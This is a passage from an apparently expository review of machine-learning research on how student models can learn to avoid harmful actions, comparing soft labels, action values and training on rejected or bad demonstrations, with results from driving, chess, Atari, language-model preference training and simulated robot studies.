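Soft labels may also allow a smaller student network. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks trained to an average loss below ε. With soft labels, on the order of 1/(γ²ε) neurons are enough, where γ measures how cleanly the classes separate. Their guarantee for hard labels requires on the order of ln(1/ε)/γ⁴. If γ and ε are both 0.01, that is about 1 million neurons with soft labels and 460 million with hard labels, ignoring constants. These sizes are sufficient in theory, and a real student could need far fewer neurons.

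### A driving teacher

This evidence doesn't show that a student avoids more accidents. The most direct comparison of accidents comes from simulated driving. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained a teacher, Roach, in the driving simulator CARLA. Roach sees an exact overhead map of the road and traffic. It learned by trial and error and was penalized for collisions and for running red lights. Its students see the road only through a camera.

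The students first learned from recordings of Roach's driving. They then drove in five further rounds of training, with Roach supplying the labels for the situations they got into. One student learned to match Roach's single preferred steering and acceleration, while another used forward KL to match Roach's probability distribution over steering and acceleration.

Zhang and colleagues tested the students in busy traffic, in familiar and new surroundings. The table gives infractions per kilometre, with the standard deviation over three evaluation seeds.

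| Town and weather | Vehicle collisions, action student | Vehicle collisions, distribution student | Red lights run, action student | Red lights run, distribution student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both familiar | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.07 |
| New weather | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.24 ± 0.37 | 0.69 ± 0.19 | 0.60 ± 0.18 |
| New town | 0.72 ± 0.80 | 0.30 ± 0.31 | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 0.74 ± 0.18 |
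| Both new | 1.36 ± 1.10 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 1.40 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

Only the last row supports soft labels. In a new town with new weather, the distribution student hit vehicles less than half as often as the action student and ran about half as many red lights. It also completed 74% of its routes without a collision or getting stuck, compared with 57% for the action student. It still did much worse than Roach, which had 0.04 vehicle collisions and ran 0.16 red lights per kilometre.

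The difference in red lights is well outside the spread between runs, but the difference in collisions is not, because the action student's collision rate varied so much. The three seeds are also repeated tests of the same students, so they don't show how much the results would vary if Zhang and colleagues had trained new ones. In the familiar town and weather, the distribution student ran twice as many red lights as the action student, and in the two middle rows the students performed about equally well.

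On a second benchmark, the offline LeaderBoard, the distribution student had the lower driving score in all four combinations of town and weather. This benchmark has more varied roads, including motorways and roundabouts, and Zhang and colleagues ran each student on it once per condition. In a new town with new weather, the distribution student scored 30 out of 100 against the other student's 41 and ran 1.31 red lights per kilometre against 0.88, although it hit fewer vehicles (0.42 against 0.61).

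The two students also differed in more than their labels. The distribution student started with weights copied from its teacher, Roach, in the part of the network that outputs actions. In the new weather, a simulator fault sometimes made puddles appear as black patches, which the camera-based students often treated as obstacles. Some of the advantage in the last row could come from coping better with puddles.

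Roach's distribution also carries much less information than a score for every action. It has two numbers for steering and two for acceleration, and each pair sets the centre and spread of a smooth curve. A student can learn Roach's confidence in braking from these numbers, but none of them is a separate score for running a red light. Zhang and colleagues also trained one student to predict Roach's estimate of future reward, a single number per situation. In a new town with new weather, that student had 0.34 ± 0.31 vehicle collisions and ran 0.72 ± 0.09 red lights per kilometre, no clear improvement over training on the distribution alone.

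### Whether the order of the wrong answers matters

Soft labels might help by showing the student how hard each example is, regardless of how they divide probability among the wrong answers. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested this on CIFAR-100 with students of the same design as their teachers. Some students received the teacher's full probabilities. Others received a version that kept the top probability in place and shuffled the rest among the other 99 classes. A third group learned from the ordinary correct labels, with more weight on examples where the teacher was confident.

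| Size of network | Teacher's error | Full probabilities | Shuffled probabilities | Confidence weights only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3 million parameters | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

On average, the full probabilities reduced the error by 0.99 percentage points, the shuffled ones by 0.38 and the confidence weights by 0.11. So more than half of the benefit depended on matching each probability to the right class, but over a third remained after shuffling. A student can become more accurate with soft labels while learning nothing about which wrong answers the teacher ranks lowest. The test also can't separate the effect of the near misses from that of the lowest-ranked answers, since the shuffle moved both. Most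 of the useful information may be in the teacher's second and third choices, while the answers it avoids are usually at the bottom of the ranking.

### Students that do not match their teachers

The case for soft labels assumes that the student learns to match them, and often it doesn't. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often a student and teacher give the same top answer on new images. On MNIST, with a small network and plenty of extra data, the student and teacher agreed more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the best result was about 86%, with a group of five networks as the teacher. When a single network taught a student of identical design, agreement stayed below 80% even with many artificial images added to the transfer data.

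A student of identical design could copy its teacher perfectly, so size can't be the explanation. Stanton and colleagues found that the main problem was optimisation, with training stopping at a poor solution. In one experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the student's training data after 300 passes through it, and on 83% after 5,000. When they started the student's weights more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement reached nearly 100%. This method can't be used when the student is smaller or has a different design.

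In many cases, a student that had learned from an unrelated teacher agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did. Two good classifiers agree on most images because both are usually right, so high agreement is weak evidence that anything specific to the teacher has passed to the student.

Better scores are weak evidence too. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025). Distillation raised the average performance of the smaller models by up to 10%, but on mathematical problems they found no significant correlation between how well a student did and how often it gave the teacher's answer.

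For avoidance, the bottom of the ranking matters more than the top answer. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared the whole ranking in a study of more than 4,000 models. It measured the share of places in the ranking where teacher and student have different classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, this share was 0.939 for both distilled students and control models trained without a teacher, so both matched the teacher in only about 12 places.

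This measure is very strict. A student that moved every class down one place would count as disagreeing completely, even though it would still rank almost the same answers last. The teacher in this experiment had also nearly memorised its training images, giving the correct answer a probability of about 0.999 on a typical one. Its soft labels were therefore almost hard labels, and the student could learn little from them. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on distorted images, which left it less certain, the disagreement was 0.943 for distilled students and 0.959 for the controls. The distilled students now learned a little about the ranking from the teacher.

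The students learned mainly the teacher's mistakes. With the less certain teachers, distillation raised agreement between student and teacher by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, and by far less on images it got right. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, agreement rose by about 10 points where the teacher was wrong and just over 2 where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety risk, because a student may pick up a teacher's faults more readily than its strengths. A less worrying reading is that the teacher's influence is easiest to see in its mistakes, because the student can learn the right answers from the data. An avoidance that appears nowhere in the data would also have to come from the teacher, and these results show that soft labels can transmit behavior the data doesn't teach, though they would transmit a mistaken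 avoidance just as well.

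## The case for action values

No student copies its teacher perfectly, but training on action values can help it avoid at least the most harmful mistakes. Action values show how much the teacher would lose by taking a different action. The teacher's probabilities show only how often it takes each action, so a student trained on them alone can't distinguish a harmless departure from a fatal one.

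### Working out values from probabilities

As the cliff example showed, the exact probabilities of a softmax teacher and its temperature reveal the gaps between its scores. If those scores are action values, taking logarithms of the formula gives

T ln p(a) = Q(a) − V, where V = T ln Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

V is the same for every action in a state. For the cliff walker, whose temperature is 2, V is 2 × ln 241.1, or 10.97.

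| Action | Value | ln p | 2 × ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk on | 10 | −0.49 | −0.97 |
| Walk slowly | 9 | −0.99 | −1.97 |
| Turn back | 2 | −4.49 | −8.97 |
| Step off (broken leg) | −20 | −15.49 | −30.97 |
| Step off (fatal fall) | −100 | −55.49 | −110.97 |

Each number in the last column is the action's value divided by the temperature, minus 10.97. The logarithms for the two drops, about −15.5 and −55.5, differ by 40, which is the value gap of 80 divided by the temperature. Whether a developer stores probabilities or their logarithms can matter. A common 16-bit format has no positive value below about 6 in 100 million, so it would round the probability of the fatal step to zero, but it can easily hold the logarithm, −55.5.

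A student that doesn't know the temperature can still recover the relative sizes of the gaps. Walking slowly and stepping off both score below walking on, but the gap for stepping off is 30 times as large if the drop breaks a leg, and 110 times as large if it kills.

V is harder to recover, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, proves that a softmax policy determines action values only up to such a constant in each state. But choices in earlier states also carry information about V. A landslide that threatens the whole path and lowers all four action values by 50 doesn't change the walker's choices there, but it also lowers the value of entering the path, which affects the walker's probabilities at the previous junction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability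 in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a softmax teacher's probabilities in every state determine its rewards except for two kinds of change, neither of which alters the best policy in the same environment.

### Where this fails

A teacher with a temperature of zero would walk on even if stepping off were worth 9.9, so its probabilities show only which action is best.

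A teacher that makes mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than one that doesn't. Skalse and colleagues compare two people who judge which of two outcomes is better. If the first never errs, a student learns the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. If the second errs according to the softmax formula, the student can learn this from the error rate. At a temperature of 2, such a judge would prefer walking slowly to walking on 38% of the time, but turning back only 1.8% of the time. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. For example, if a walker falls only when a foot slips, the number of falls reflects how slippery the path is, not how bad it is to fall.

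Language models are a harder case. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model's logits are always the optimal action values for some reward function, in a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety. But that reward function may be badly behaved and need not have anything to do with harm, so the proof doesn't show that every language model can serve as a teacher of values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the teacher's own probabilities is always one reward that fits. Under that reward, a harmless word such as "aardvark" gets a low reward just because the teacher rarely writes it.

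In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), a string's probability depends on how likely its message is and on whether the string expresses that message grammatically. A grammatical sentence about a rare event can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence about a common one.

A developer can remove some of this ambiguity for a model trained on people's preferences by comparing its probabilities before and after that training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one, multiplied by a constant, equals the reward for a token plus the change in the value of the state. Suppose an obscure surname and the first word of a dangerous instruction each have a probability of one in a million after training. The surname's log-ratio is 0 if it had the same probability before, while the dangerous word's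 is −9.2 if it started at one in a hundred. The comparison distinguishes the word that training discouraged from the word that was always rare, but a student that receives only the final model's probabilities can't make that comparison.

Even these ratios are imperfect measures of value. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* found that they depend heavily on an answer's exact words, so training can raise the score of one answer while leaving a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lowering it. Across six language models, the ratios were generally less accurate than scores from a separate reward output when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. They did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. If the same holds for dangerous instructions, a low score for one wording may not extend to another.

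The same study shows how far a model's scores can differ from its behaviour. The researchers trained a model on pairs of right and wrong routes through a network of points, where a right route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's log-ratios were higher for the right route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model could not produce any right routes.

### Learning what mistakes cost

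A student can also learn values by watching what happens after a mistake. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced a method for this called AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate"). Its motivating example is a car near the edge of a cliff. In DAgger, an earlier method, the student drives and the expert labels each situation the student gets into with the action the expert would take. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. If the expert just goes straight once the car has gone over the edge, it is easy to imitate from then on, so the student may learn to go over the edge.

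AggreVaTe replaces the count of disagreements with the expert's cost-to-go, which is the total future cost if the student takes an action and the expert handles everything afterwards. It is an action value with the sign reversed. Training goes in rounds, and each round repeats these steps many times:

1. The student drives until a random moment. In the first round, the expert drives instead.
2. At that moment, the program tries one action, which may be a bad one.
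3. The expert takes over until the end of the task, and the program adds up the cost.
4. The program records the situation, the action and the total cost.

At the end of the round, the student trains on the records from every round so far. In the simplest variant, it learns to predict the cost of each action by minimising the squared error, and takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. After the last round, the developer keeps the version of the student that did best in validation.

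The difference from plain imitation matters most when the student can't copy the expert exactly. Suppose the expert always walks on along the cliff path, and a small network can learn only one of two policies. The first walks slowly on 10% of visits, the second steps off the edge on 1%, and both otherwise match the expert. Plain imitation favours the second because it disagrees with the expert less often. But the first loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in value per visit, while the second loses 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 if the drop breaks a leg and 1.1 if it kills. AggreVaTe therefore favours the policy that walks slowly.

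Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough rounds and data, the student's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most the number of steps times an average loss per decision. The loss is the cost-to-go of the action chosen by the best policy the student can represent, minus that of the best action. The guarantee is weaker when the student learns by regression and tries actions at random, because the bound then depends on the square root of the prediction error. With four actions, 100 steps and an excess squared error of 0.0001, the bound allows an extra cost of 4, out of a worst possible total of 100.

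Viano and colleagues add that a small network may be able to represent an expert's values even when it can't represent the expert's policy.

However, someone has to try the dangerous action. A program that chooses among four actions at random will step off the cliff in a quarter of its trials at the edge, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Ross and Bagnell also allow the expert to supply the costs, and argue that even a crude estimate, such as assigning a very high cost to driving off a cliff, may improve the student.

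### Values that mislead the student

The cost-to-go assumes that the expert takes over after the action, so it can understate the danger to the student. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same goal, a short, narrow one with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. If the expert's cost-to-go is 5 on the short road and 8 on the long one, AggreVaTe teaches the student to take the short road. If no policy the student can learn can stay on that road, the student eventually falls.

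Plain imitation would fail here too, since the expert takes the short road. But the example shows that values measure only how bad a mistake is for an expert, who may not need to avoid things that would kill a beginner. SEARN, an older method, would reveal the danger because it measures the loss from continuing with the student's own policy. Ross and Bagnell think this may be impractical for imitation learning.

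Action values can also mislead when the environment changes. For example, a step close to the edge might be worth 9 in dry weather, when the walker slips one time in a hundred. The step could be worth 10 with a firm foothold and −90 with a slip, or 9.1 and −0.9. Both average 9, so the action value doesn't distinguish them. On ice, where the walker slips one time in five, the step would be worth −10 in the first case and 7.1 in the second.

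Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, the action values in one environment put no limit on the expected reward of any action whose outcome probabilities differ in another environment. A student that must act in new conditions may need information about what could go wrong and how likely it is, as well as the average reward.

### Ranking chess moves

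The clearest evidence that values improve a student's ranking of actions comes from chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took positions from 10 million online games and used the chess program Stockfish 16 as the teacher. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion action values. Most of the legal moves were poor, so the data contained a lot of information about what Stockfish avoids.

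Ruoss and colleagues compared three training signals, using positions from 1 million games and a network with 9 million parameters. The action-value student learned to predict the chance of winning after a given move. The state-value student learned to predict the chance of winning from a given position, and chose moves by scoring each position it could reach. One of the driving students received a similar signal from Roach, with one score per situation. The cloned student learned only Stockfish's top move.

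They measured the students' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of legal moves that student and teacher put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. They also tested the students on 1,000 chess puzzles, where a student had to find the entire sequence of correct moves.

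| What the student learned | Kendall's tau | Best move found | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action values | 0.259 | 63.0% | 83.3% |
| State values | 0.215 | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| Top choices | 0.116 | 56.7% | 65.7% |

The cloned student found the best move nearly as often as the others, but its ranking of the rest was much worse. Ignoring ties, its tau of 0.116 means that it put about 56% of pairs of moves in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The action-value student ordered about 63% correctly, still far from matching Stockfish's ranking.

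Tau doesn't measure how serious an error is. If a student on the cliff scores the four actions 10, 4, 1 and 3, it orders five of the six pairs correctly and gets a tau of 0.67, even though it ranks stepping off above turning back.

The comparison also favoured the action-value student because it trained on 1.6 billion scored moves, while the other two had about 55 million examples each. In an appendix, Ruoss and colleagues trained all three on 40 million examples. The action-value student still ranked moves best, but the state-value student now did slightly better on the other measures. In a tournament, these two students were level within the margin of error, at 252 and 264 rating points above the cloned student. A lead of 250 points means an expected score of about 81%. In the earlier comparison, which used data from the same number of games for each student, the action-value student led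 the cloned one by 492 points.

Which comparison is fairer depends on how much computation the scores take. Forty million scores cover every legal move in only about 1.4 million positions, so a developer who has to compute each score separately might prefer to spread them over more positions. But in this experiment, Stockfish had to score every legal move to find its top choice. The cloned student's data came from the same calculations but kept only the top move in each position.

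Ruoss and colleagues didn't test soft labels, but they suspect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap between the cloned student and the state-value student. Their results therefore show that values are better than top choices for learning a ranking, but not whether they are better than probabilities.

Chess values also don't separate some disasters from worse ones. Ruoss and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores, which are in hundredths of a pawn, into chances of winning between 0% and 100%, and divided this range into 128 bands for their main models. By their formula, a player who is a bishop down (about three pawns) has a 25% chance of winning, and a player who is a queen down (about nine) has a 3.5% chance. Anything worse than about 13 pawns down falls into the lowest band. This hardly matters in chess, because the game is already lost,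 but on the cliff the same kind of conversion could put a broken leg and a death in the same band.

The largest model, with 270 million parameters and trained on all 15.3 billion values, solved 95.4% of a larger set of 10,000 puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating against people in fast online games. It did much worse against other programs. Strong players who reviewed its games found that a single tactical blunder had caused most of those losses, even though the model had trained on billions of scores for bad moves.

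### Moves that nobody scored

Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether the students could pick legal moves without help. In normal play, a separate program lists the legal moves and the student chooses among them. For this test, the researchers removed the list and had two of the students choose from all 1,968 moves that the notation can express.

| Source of the positions | Cloned student's choice legal | Action-value student's choice legal |
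| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard openings | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles | 99.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary test games | 99.5% | 0.5% |

On the ordinary test boards, the action-value student picked legal moves less often than a program choosing at random, which would pick one about 1.5% of the time. Stockfish never scored illegal moves, so training never corrected the student's predictions for them. The student picks the move with the highest prediction, and among more than 1,900 arbitrary predictions, at least one is likely to be far too high.

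The cloned student was never trained on a score for an illegal move either. But the cross-entropy loss lowers the logit of every move that isn't the target, so training on each of Stockfish's choices made every illegal move less likely.

Ruoss and colleagues say that the test doesn't really make sense for the action-value student, because illegal moves have no value. That is fair for chess, where the rules determine which moves to exclude. But a developer who wants a robot to avoid dangerous actions may have no list of actions to exclude. If the teacher scores only the actions it considers reasonable, the student may give an unscored, dangerous action a high value. Training on the teacher's choices alone would then be safer.

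### Atari scores

Rusu and colleagues compared training on action values directly with training on soft labels, and the students trained on values did worse. Their Atari teachers had learned to play by predicting the value of each action. They trained some students on the teachers' top choices, some on soft labels, and some to match these values by minimising the squared error. All the students had the same network design as their teachers. The table gives the students' game scores as a percentage of the teacher's.

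| Game | Action values | Top choices | Soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

The value student came last in all four games, though by very little in Pong. Rusu and colleagues report that it did reduce the squared error. The problem was that the action values were close together, because an Atari program acts many times a second and can usually correct a poor action a moment later. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.9 and the student swaps their values, the total squared error is only 0.02, but the student chooses the wrong action. Predicting −19 for an action worth −20 produces a larger squared error, 1, without changing the student's choice.

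This weakness could be an advantage for avoidance. Squared error is poor at separating good actions from slightly better ones, but it is much better at separating good actions from disasters. For example, if a student predicts −5 for a fatal fall worth −100, the squared error is 9,025, which produces a strong training signal to correct the prediction.

The choice of loss may explain part of the result. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divided the range of values into bands and trained networks to predict the right band, with some probability on its neighbours. Compared with squared error, this banded loss raised peak performance on simulated robot-arm tasks by 67% and also improved results on Atari. But these networks learned from rewards, and their targets were noisy and kept changing. When the Atari games had no added randomness, the two losses did about equally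 well. A student copying a fixed teacher has a more stable target. In the chess study, students trained on action values solved 82.0% of puzzles with the banded loss and 80.8% with squared error. Both beat the cloned student, but they were trained on far more data.

The teachers' values may also have been less reliable than Stockfish's. An Atari teacher of this kind learns what an action is worth by taking it and observing what follows, so its estimates are likely to be worst for actions it rarely takes. Any value it gives to a disastrous action it has never tried could be little more than a guess. Stockfish, by contrast, analysed every legal move separately, including the terrible ones.

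Rusu and colleagues measured game scores, which don't isolate how well a student avoids bad actions. A player who misses a ball in Breakout loses a life, so poor avoidance could lower the score, but so could a slow choice between two safe movements. A student that identified every fatal action could still have scored lowest if it often confused the good ones. The students that beat their teacher at Q*bert were also not copying it exactly.

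## The case for teaching avoidances directly

If an avoidance matters, a developer can show the student the bad action and mark it as bad. On this view, developers should not rely on the student to infer a rare danger from choices, probabilities or values collected for another purpose. A single comparison, "turn back rather than step off", produces a strong training signal whenever the student ranks the two actions in the wrong order, even if the teacher steps off only twice in ten million visits.

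### Learning from comparisons

Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every action a score r. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(d)

where d is the margin r(A) − r(B) and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln σ(d), and its gradient with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(d). A student that wrongly scores stepping off two points above turning back gets a push of 0.88. Once it scores turning back five points higher, the push is only 0.007.

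The label is the same whether the fall breaks a leg or kills. The loss also keeps decreasing as the margin grows, so the student's final margin depends on when training stops, not on how bad the fall is.

A graded label restores the margin by recording the probability s that A is better. The loss becomes −s ln σ(d) − (1 − s) ln σ(−d), and its derivative, σ(d) − s, is zero when the margin d is ln(s/(1 − s)). A label of 0.9 therefore trains the student toward a margin of 2.2, and a label of 0.99 toward 4.6. Graded labels work less well for catastrophes. If the scores are the cliff walker's values divided by the temperature of 2, the correct label for preferring turning back to stepping off is 0.99998 for the broken leg and about 7 × 10⁻²³ below 1 for the fatal fall. No human judge can express that difference. A developer who has the teacher's scores could train the student directly on the margins,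 which are 11 and 51.

Even a bare label can reveal how bad a fall is if one of the options is a gamble. The judge will prefer the short cut across loose stones to walking on if a fall is worth −20, but not if it is worth −100, so the judge's choice shows which of the two values is right.

Comparisons also don't set a zero point, since adding a constant to both scores leaves the comparison unchanged. A student can learn that one answer is less harmful than another without learning that both are unacceptable. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adds a zero point for harm. People compare answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. One model learns a reward for helpfulness, and another learns a harm score that should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones.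 The language model is then trained to maximise the reward minus a weighted harm score, and the weight rises while the average harm score is above a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a model could meet it and still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

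−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π is the model's current probability for the answer, π₀ is its probability before this training, and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two log-ratios matters. Suppose a student turns back with probability 0.20 and steps off with probability 0.05. If training changes these to 0.10 and 0.001, the loss falls because turning back is now 100 times as likely as stepping off, up from 4 times. But the student turns back half as often as before, and the rest of the probability has gone to actions that the comparison didn't mention.

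This couldn't happen if every action had its own independent logit, because the gradient would only raise the preferred logit and lower the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how a language model computes its logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which can favour a third token.

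For example, let the vectors be (3, 1) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (−1, 1). For each unit of movement, the logit of "No" changes by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +4. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also changes the token vectors, which the example ignores.)

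Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" still fell, from 0.85 to 0.01 at the largest drop, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

They then tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on new requests were similar. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to make one refusal less likely than another.

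To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues sum the model's hidden states over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for answer length, raised the refusal rates. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

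Falling probabilities can be harmless, because the probability may go to equally good answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that preferred and rejected answers both became much less likely on test data. Training that teaches an avoidance should therefore compare a clearly safe answer with a clearly dangerous one. Razin and colleagues found no such damage when they trained on human-labelled pairs of this kind.

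### Training on rejected answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found considerable toxic text among the preferred answers in existing safety datasets. Because DPO makes a model more likely to produce such text, they discarded the preferred answers and kept only the rejected ones.

Distributional dispreference optimization replaces the preferred answer in DPO with an average over 11 answers that the model wrote itself. The model learns to make the rejected answer less likely relative to its own typical answers. This specifies where the probability taken from rejected answers should go, unlike a loss that only pushes down rejected answers.

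Duan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with about 14,000 training prompts. Two reward models from the Safe RLHF project scored harm (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, and ties don't count as wins.

| Training | Harm | Helpfulness | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
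| Imitate preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| Push down rejected answers only | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, own answers over rejected ones | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| Distributional dispreference optimization | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Training the model to make the rejected answers less likely barely reduced harm, while using the model's own answers as the alternative reduced it a great deal. Duan and colleagues got those answers by adding instructions to the prompts, including moral ones, to make the text more varied and less harmful. Without the instructions, the harm score was 1.09, hardly better than with no training. So the method relied on the model already being able to answer harmlessly when told to, and the rejected answers alone would not have taught it much.

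### Good and bad demonstrations

Robots and game-playing programs can learn from whole runs marked as bad. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where the student has a small set of bad runs and a large unlabelled set of good and bad ones, but can't practise in the environment. Simply maximising the KL divergence from the bad runs makes training unstable, because the divergence has no upper limit.

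SafeDICE subtracts the bad behaviour instead. Let U be how often each combination of state and action occurs in the unlabelled runs, and N how often it occurs in the bad ones. If a share α of the unlabelled data is bad, the good behaviour is

(U − αN) / (1 − α)

The student imitates this difference, constrained to what is achievable in the environment. α is unknown, so SafeDICE estimates it as the smallest value of U/N, the largest share that leaves no negative frequencies. The following hypothetical example shows a single state on the cliff path, with α = 0.10/0.50 = 0.2.

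| Action | Unlabelled runs | Bad runs | What the student imitates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk on | 60% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Walk slowly | 25% | 0% | 31.25% |
| Walk along the edge | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Cross loose stones | 5% | 0% | 6.25% |

The student never walks along the edge, but it still walks on, even though walking on made up half the actions in the bad runs. If crossing loose stones is also dangerous, the student does it more often than the people in the unlabelled runs, because the bad examples don't include it.

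In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) use the Bradley–Terry loss to learn a cost for each action. They train the cost model to give a group of segments from bad runs a higher average cost than a group from unlabelled runs. The student then imitates the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

The simulated tests used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones. Three tasks had a speed limit for a walking or swimming robot, and three had hazards to steer around. In the table, a return of 1 and a cost of 0 match a reference program trained with the true rewards and costs.

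| Task | Plain imitation: return, cost | SafeDICE: return, cost | SafeMIL: return, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.97, 14.7 | 0.97, 6.9 | 0.99, 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.87, 89.8 | 0.88, 142.6 | 0.87, 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 1.00, 38.5 | 1.01, 41.0 | 0.95, 0.9 |
| Circle, hazards | 1.08, 83.4 | 1.04, 65.4 | 0.94, 39.2 |
| Goal, hazards | 1.70, 10.3 | 1.75, 11.1 | 1.46, 5.6 |
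| Button, hazards | 1.02, −10.7 | 1.08, −11.1 | 0.95, −10.3 |

SafeMIL greatly reduced the cost in the speed-limit tasks with little or no loss of return, but it did less well around hazards. In the Circle task, a simpler method that learned a reward from the same kind of comparison had a cost of only 4.8. SafeDICE was clearly safer than plain imitation only in the Circle task.

Average cost also doesn't show how bad the worst runs are. In the Button task, SafeMIL's average cost was about 10 below the reference program's, but its average over the worst fifth of its runs was 97 above the reference program's average.

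If good runs are also available, a student can be trained to imitate them and avoid the bad ones. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, minimise the KL divergence from the good behaviour minus α times the KL divergence from the bad. They prove that this objective is convex, and therefore much easier to optimise, when α is at most 1. In a single state with α = 0.5, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to g²/b, where g and b are its frequencies in the good and bad runs. If there are only two actions, one that makes up 1% of the good runs and 50% of the bad ones gets a probability of about 0.01%.

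Over 18 datasets of simulated robot tasks, their method averaged 94.1 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Without the bad runs it averaged 78.8, and SafeDICE averaged 19.5. The bad runs came from random or mediocre players and were clumsy rather than dangerous, and the scores measure return. So the results show that marked failures help a student learn a skill, but they are weaker evidence that marked failures teach it to avoid harm.

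### Rewarding paths that an expert declined

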